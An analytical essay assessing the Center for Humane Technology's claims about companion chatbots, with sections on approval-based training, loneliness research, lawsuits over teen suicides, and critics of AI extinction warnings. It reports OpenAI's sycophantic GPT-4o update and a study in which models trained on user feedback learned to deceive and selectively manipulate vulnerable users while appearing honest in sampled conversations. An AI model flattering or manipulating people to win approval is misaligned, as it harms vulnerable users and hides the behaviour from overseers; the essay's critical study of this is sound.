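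Meta's internal rules are better evidence of what a company was willing to accept. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the rules had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The rules show that staff approved the behavior, but not that they did so to make children dependent on the chatbots.

Users become attached to general assistants such as ChatGPT as a side effect, which can make a model hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users mourned a "friend", a "therapist" and a "mother", according to Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI*. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

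The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that policymakers gain nothing by separating companion apps from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. That makes sense for protecting users, because a lonely person can come to harm with either, but the distinction is more useful for judging CHT's claim about incentives, since only companion apps clearly make their money from the user's bond with the chatbot.

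### Training on approval

Companies can train either kind of product on users' approval, which is the closest counterpart to ranking a feed by engagement. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

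In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI's account supports CHT's description of the mechanism and counts against any suggestion that the company wanted the model to be sycophantic. It does not show how many users the update harmed.

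Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version in experiments. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes how they trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate and deceive, for example by encouraging a user to take drugs when the user wanted to hear that. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while treating everyone else properly.

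A hypothetical example shows why training would favor this. Of 100 users, 98 approve of honest answers 80 percent of the time and flattering ones 60 percent of the time. The other two are vulnerable, and approve of honest answers 30 percent of the time and flattering ones 90 percent of the time.

| Policy | Expected approvals per 100 users |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 79.0 |
| Flatters everyone | 60.6 |
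| Honest with 98, flatters the vulnerable two | 80.2 |

A chatbot scores highest when it flatters only some users, and does badly when it flatters everyone. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would find honest answers in 98 percent of them.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad examples. These measures sometimes helped and sometimes made the manipulation subtler. The experiment shows that training a model on user approval can cause manipulation, but the users were simulated and approval was the main target. Commercial developers combine many training signals, and OpenAI's failure came from combining them badly.

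### Loneliness and dependence

AI companions make some people feel better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. They also found reductions over a week. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 percent reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on existing users' own accounts, so it cannot establish that Replika saved anyone, but it would be wrong to dismiss those accounts.

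In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people.

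This is the trial's most quoted result, but it is only a correlation. The researchers randomized the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so some people may have talked more because they were already lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. In the randomized comparisons, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent, while impersonal conversations went with greater dependence among heavy users. The findings on dependence complicate Stein's recommendation to keep chatbots to narrow tasks such as teaching math.

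In trials with 3,532 people, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested the supposed cause more directly by varying how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user (*Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, 2025). Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. So a designer can increase attachment without making people better off, as CHT claims. But a lack of benefit is much less serious than the damage Stein describes, which would take years to appear and might appear mainly in children.

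CHT argues that a product can help the people who benefit from AI companions without posing as their friend. Stein wants therapeutic software to rely on techniques such as mindfulness exercises rather than simulated affection. A trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, offers some support for this. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) found larger reductions in depression and anxiety among its users than among people on a waiting list. But the users also reported a bond with Therabot comparable to the bond patients form with human therapists, so technique and attachment may be hard to separate.

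### The lawsuits

CHT has helped take its argument to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleges that he became dependent on the app, that its characters sent him romantic and sexual messages, and that it failed to respond properly when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers set out these claims in Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. As an expert consultant to her legal team, CHT explained the technology, researched the app's design, and helped shape the argument that the race to build AGI had led to missing safeguards. CHT's descriptions of the case therefore come from Garcia's side.

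In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. CHT called the ruling a significant precedent. It was an important early win, but it does not bind other courts, and the judge did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

No jury has decided that either. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, with no admission of liability in the filings. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case.

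*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach" to their 16-year-old son. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they claim wrongful death, product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. CHT had a narrower role in this case; its *Case Studies* describes it as a consultant to the lawyers "on the launch of the case".

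The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined the suit with 11 others in February 2026, over the Raines' opposition. Other plaintiffs in that group allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner, sycophancy and constant availability to foster dependency, which is nearly the mechanism CHT describes. The cases remain at an early stage. The court approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

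Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, but they also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it was trying to build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If these cases reach discovery, internal documents could show the company's intent far better than the chatbots' replies can.

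### Rules for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly begun by requiring disclosure and crisis procedures. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if they could reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for suicidal users. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by violations can sue. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. The GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors.

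Reminding users that a chatbot is artificial may do little for those who already know this and are attached to the chatbot anyway. In a related criticism, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) faults Britain's Online Safety Act for focusing on harmful content and child protection while neglecting designs that make users believe a chatbot cares about them.

The AI LEAD Act, which CHT supports, would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government bring product liability suits against a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn. The *Garcia* ruling suggests that some of these suits are already possible under state law, but with a federal statute, each plaintiff would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product. It would still be difficult to prove that the design caused the harm, particularly when a user was already unwell.

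### Do companies profit from dependence?

When a company charges a flat monthly fee, longer conversations only add to its computing costs, but it still gains from customers who are too attached to cancel. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot costs $20 a month. An ordinary subscriber uses $4 of computing a month and has a 10 percent chance of canceling each month, so they stay for 10 months on average and bring in $160 after computing costs. An attached subscriber uses $10 of computing a month but has only a 5 percent chance of canceling, so they stay for 20 months on average and bring in $200. The attached subscriber is more profitable unless their computing costs more than $12 a month. Advertising would restore the older incentive to maximize the time users spend, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT.

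In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), Harris and Raskin also argue that companies are racing for market dominance, so revenue is the wrong thing to look at. Large numbers of users attract investors, young users may stay for life, and intimate conversations provide training data that rivals lack. This argument could explain why a company would give an expensive product to children who cannot pay for it, but it is much harder to test than the original argument about advertising because almost any popular product would fit it.

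Companies also have reasons to limit dependence. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon an app and criticize it to others. In October 2025, as lawsuits mounted, Character.AI announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. Lawyers for the families worried that suddenly cutting off teenagers who were already dependent could also harm them.

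Raskin replies that lawsuits don't deter companies because the prize is so large that it makes them "irrelevant collateral damage". If he is right, CHT's main remedy, the AI LEAD Act, is unlikely to work, because it relies on companies fearing lawsuits. Character.AI's retreat suggests that he exaggerates, at least for a small company that a few large verdicts could ruin. OpenAI and Google could absorb far larger losses, so damages would have to be much higher, or come with court orders to change the product, to have the same effect on them.

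## How AI safety and AI ethics researchers responded

Some AI safety researchers, who worry mainly about losing control of AI, now treat Harris as an ally, though several doubted his claims about social media. AI ethics researchers, who focus more on present harms such as bias and labor exploitation, have attacked extinction warnings in general but have written little about CHT itself. Most of the criticism that names Harris comes from journalists and commentators outside both groups.

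### Effective altruists and social media

Harris complained that the effective altruism movement, whose conference he attended in about 2015, was "completely oblivious" to the dangers of social media. His view of social media feeds did not change, but according to The Singju Post's transcript, he later changed his mind about advanced AI because of a sudden jump in what the models could do, such as GPT-4's expected ability to pass the bar exam.

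By 2019 some effective altruists considered feeds a serious problem. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon opened *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) with a quotation from CHT and argued that recommender systems were among the best problems for the movement to work on. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human life a year. Using better recommendations to improve that time by only 1 percent would be worth a million years of healthy life a year.

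But their main argument concerned future AI. Recommender systems have billions of users and face constant attempts at manipulation, so researchers could test alignment methods on them and quickly learn which ones fail. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that this work might reduce the risk from advanced AI by 0.01 to 0.1 percent. They put that risk at 3 billion healthy years lost annually, so the work would save 300,000 to 3 million of them, about the same as the direct benefit. Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

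Harris blames bad feeds on a business model that rewards them, but Vendrov and Nixon thought the main obstacle to better ones was research too difficult and risky for any one company to fund. They expected companies to invest heavily once someone showed that a better feed was practical and profitable, and they thought a few dozen researchers could speed up the change by several years without any new law. Engagement still dominated the major platforms' rankings in 2025, which fits Harris's explanation somewhat better, though one would also expect this if nobody had done the research.

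Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied that he was "pretty unconvinced that there even is a major problem". Two of the post's four links on harm went to news articles, and he did not think the two studies it linked supported the claims. He was not convinced that feeds were harmless either. But he argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody could tell whether a given change would help or hurt, and that people whose real concern was advanced AI should work on that directly. He had already considered some of Harris's arguments, he said. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative".

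An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommendations asked how anyone would measure whether a feed was aligned. The engineer pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so it ought to give people what they want. This is close to Harris's reasoning about who pays. Another reader answered that YouTube's recommendations took up so much of their time that they had been trying to turn them off.

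In *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*, 80,000 Hours called Harris arguably the most prominent person working on the harms of social media, and the host raised objections at length. The host also asked effective altruists to look into the subject themselves, and in December 2020 a listener responded with *Looking for collaborators after last 80k podcast*. Effective altruists had noticed the problem by then, but some had examined the evidence and found it thin.

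### Taking the warning to the public

After the calls from laboratory employees in January 2023, Harris and Raskin interviewed people Harris describes as the top 100 in AI, and turned the interviews into a talk, "The AI Dilemma". Safety researchers published much less about the talk than journalists did, so it is hard to know what the field as a whole thought of it. Safety researchers have argued more openly about whether AI safety needs popular campaigners.

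Harris's model is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Everyone already knew what an atomic bomb did, he said on *Making Sense*, but the film made people face it. He noted that Ronald Reagan wrote of feeling depressed after watching it. He also repeated a story that the White House later sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a note crediting the film with helping to make the Reykjavik summit possible. Meyer has called that story a myth. Reagan's reaction is evidence that a film can move a president, but it is much harder to show that the film changed his policy.

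Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) made the case for a broader AI safety movement, though it did not discuss CHT. For years the field had relied on private access to officials and executives, partly because it feared publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organized constituencies will shape the result. He wanted safety advocates to start with jobs, children and data centers, because people come to protests about those issues. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, called such subjects "side roads" to the same destination.

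Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argued against this approach. He feared that a movement that took up every complaint about AI would drop extinction, its original concern, when legislators began to bargain. Popular measures do not always make good policy, and researchers could lose their credibility as experts if a campaign is badly run. Sherman's career illustrates this risk to credibility. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He later said he regretted the wording.

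CHT's strategy is close to McCoy's. It uses chatbots that harm teenagers to introduce the public to a race that could end in loss of control. Leicht's worry applies here too, since the bills CHT has helped to promote deal mostly with liability and companion chatbots, and no comparable bill supports the ban on self-improving AI that Harris asks for in interviews. But a campaign on extinction alone might not do better, because it would start with little support. According to Transformer, every demographic group polled in 2025 ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) long regarded public persuasion as a distraction but have since turned to it.

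### Criti-hype and the distraction argument

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that accepts an industry's claims about the power of its products but presents them as threats instead of promises. Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* took up the idea, and its hosts admitted that their own publication often published criti-hype.

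Vinsel has directed a similar objection at Harris. In March 2023, Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned of AI's "godlike powers" in a *New York Times* article. According to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), Vinsel called Harris and Harari "two of the worst thinkers on new technologies" and accused them of writing without empirical inquiry. The Techdirt article also cited the journalist Joseph Bernstein's point that alarm over Facebook's power to persuade people helps the company sell advertising.

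The charge has some force when applied to persuasion. Harris said feeds could reshape what billions of people think, but the experiments on real users found smaller and less consistent effects. The charge is less convincing when applied to what AI can do. Harris's interviewer on *Making Sense* said that Anthropic held back a model from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. A frightening claim can be true even if it benefits the company, so critics still have to check it.

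According to a summary by Critical Studies of Education & Technology in *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel later complained that progressive scholars who denounce technological harms often study whichever new technology is attracting hype, and that they neglect the things already hurting people. That is a fair objection to a career spent on hypothetical AI, but Harris began with products that billions of people were using.

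Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, reject both sides of the argument between "boosters", who expect AI to bring about a utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity. Bender told KQED that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies, and that people have used the phrase since 1955 to sell the idea of a machine that can do everything. On this view, people who warn of extinction help AI companies by talking as if the advertised machine were real. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues replied that people and companies were already causing harm with AI, and that regulators should deal with transparency, accountability and exploited workers. Harris had signed the letter,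 but the reply was about the letter and not CHT.

CHT can answer that it works on present harms, as in the *Garcia* and *Raine* lawsuits over teenagers who have died. This is a good answer to the charge that it talks only about the future, but it doesn't fully answer Bender's objection. The harms she emphasizes include the use of people's work without permission, poor conditions for the workers behind AI systems and damage to the environment. A lawsuit over a chatbot's design does little to address these.

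Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, some participants read headlines about catastrophic risk, while others read about AI's immediate effects or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risk, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. So Harris's warnings probably do not make the public care less about bias or deepfakes. The experiments could not show whether such warnings affect how legislatures and foundations divide limited time and money.

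Other critics have objected to the messengers. Harris was the central figure of *The Social Dilemma*, and Zachary Loeb remarked in *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers* that many of the film's experts had built the platforms they were now denouncing. The writer Maria Farrell, quoted in a review of the film in The Psychologist, calls such people "prodigal tech bros" and asks why they receive book deals and moral authority as well as a second chance. Insiders are no better placed than anyone else to measure a product's effect on society, the point on which the film's evidence was weakest, though they do know things that outsiders cannot easily find out.

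### The extinction survey

"The AI Dilemma" included the statistic that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt examined the data behind it in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* (2023). The research group AI Impacts got the figure by surveying people from two leading machine learning conferences. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) reports the total number contacted.

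| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Contacted by AI Impacts | 4,271 |
| Answered the survey (17 percent) | 738 |
| Answered the question about losing control of AI | 162 |
| Gave a probability of 10 percent or more | 81 |

Weiss-Blatt called the claim false because 81 people cannot represent half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers. The low response rate is a more serious problem than the small sample. AI Impacts put the question to only some of its 738 respondents, but if it chose them at random, their 162 answers estimate the share of all 738 who held the view to within about 8 percentage points. However, 83 percent of the people contacted never answered the survey. If only a fifth of them shared the view, the figure for everyone contacted would be about 25 percent. People who worry about AI may well be more willing to fill in a survey about its future, though nobody knows by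 how much.

Harris also changed what the question meant. The question was about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. When he promoted the talk on Twitter, he described this as a 10 percent chance that "EVERYONE DIES". The *New York Times* article then compared it to boarding an airplane when half of its engineers had said there was a 10 percent chance it would crash. Unlike aircraft engineers, who know the machine they are judging, the respondents were guessing about systems that nobody had yet designed. Noah Giansiracusa, a professor who writes about AI risk, called the comparison "wildly misleading".

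According to The Daily Beast, the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris about the survey after the talk, and he answered, "Don't trust one survey." Weeks later, he published the airplane comparison, which relied on that one survey.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a larger survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues, found similar numbers among 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. Harris's "half" was therefore at the top of the range, but it was not a fluke of the earlier survey's small sample. The larger survey still had a low response rate, and it came from the same group, which Weiss-Blatt had also criticized for its ties to MIRI and other organizations worried about extinction. An accurate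 version of Harris's claim would be that a large minority of the researchers who answer such surveys, and perhaps half, consider the danger substantial.

Steven Levy, a technology journalist who attended the talk, objected more to its tone. In a WIRED column called "How to Start an AI Panic", he agreed that companies should be thoughtful in releasing AI but thought it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse", as Techdirt quoted him. Weiss-Blatt went further and called Harris's work "Panic-as-a-Business". She pointed out that Harris himself had explained on *60 Minutes* how outrage spreads on social media, and accused him of exploiting it. A campaign that needs attention does have a reason to exaggerate, and CHT can hardly object to being judged by its incentives. But that is a reason to check Harris's claims rather than dismiss them, and the larger survey shows that they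 sometimes hold up.

### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, includes interviews with people from all these camps. Roher is about to become a father and asks his interviewees whether it is a good time to have a child. He hears first from people who fear extinction, including Yudkowsky, then optimists, then Bender, Gebru and other critics of present harms, and finally the heads of three AI companies. Harris argues for a narrow path between releasing everything and shutting everything down.

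AI safety writers mostly liked the film. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review* (2026), called it brilliant and reported that Rob Bensinger of MIRI and the researcher David Krueger had recommended it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said in *Movie Review* (2026) that he would have had a hard time improving on the film's message. He took that message to be that technology leaders are trapped in a race they cannot escape on their own, which is CHT's central claim.

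Mowshowitz questioned one part of the race argument. The film suggests that the laboratory with the least safety wins, which assumes that making a model safer makes it less useful. He thought that safety had not made models much less useful so far. If he is right, a company can provide the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as reliably following instructions, without falling behind. Competition would still not reward the slow testing that Harris wants, because customers cannot see the disasters it prevents. Mowshowitz also wished the film had said more about whether China might agree to a halt. MIRI goes further than Harris's narrow path and wants an international treaty to stop the most dangerous development.

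Harris himself complained that the film leaves out an asymmetry between AI's benefits and its dangers. He said on *Making Sense* that a cancer drug cannot prevent an engineered plague, but a plague could destroy the society that needs the drug. This is a good reason to deal with the worst dangers first. But he overstates the asymmetry, because AI that designs drugs might also design a vaccine against the plague.

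Bender strongly disliked *The AI Doc*. She had agreed to an interview because she believed Roher wanted to make sense of the public discussion of AI. Decca Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, described the result as "hype of the doomer-booster variety" and complained that Roher did not challenge speakers' false claims, such as one speaker's claim that AI creates images "from scratch", when it depends on vast collections of other people's pictures. They preferred *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary that traces AI's history back to eugenics and covers its environmental damage and exploitative labor. Their review did not mention Harris or CHT. Mowshowitz thought some of the worries raised in Bender's part of the film were real and others "essentially fake", so the film did little to reconcile the two communities.

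Outside both groups, Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* accused the film of making extreme views look reasonable to mainstream viewers. The *Los Angeles Times*, which Slashdot quoted, called it an "aggravating soup of information and opinion". Few people saw the film at first. Aaronson watched it in a nearly empty theater, and one of his readers, citing Box Office Mojo, estimated that about 40,000 people saw it on its opening weekend. *The Social Dilemma* had reached 100 million people, according to The Singju Post.

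### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, drew a much wider coalition. CHT and Harris signed it, as did leading figures in AI safety, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal and a longtime critic of surveillance and corporate power, is the signatory closest to the ethics community. Megan Garcia, Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, and several unions and evangelical leaders also signed. As of May 2026, the list did not include Bender, Gebru, Hanna or Yudkowsky.

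Many of the declaration's demands match CHT's. It calls for developers to be liable for defective products and for companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and it opposes legal personhood for AI. It goes further than CHT's Roadmap by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. This is compatible with extinction coming last in the earlier poll, because people can support a precaution without thinking about it much.

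The declaration shows that people who disagree about how likely extinction is can still want the same laws. Someone who fears a takeover and someone who fears monopoly can both support independent oversight and an off-switch. The declaration is weaker evidence that AI safety and AI ethics researchers agree, because it has principles on privacy, concentrated power and shared prosperity, but none on biased systems, the environmental cost of AI or the treatment of the workers who label data and moderate content.
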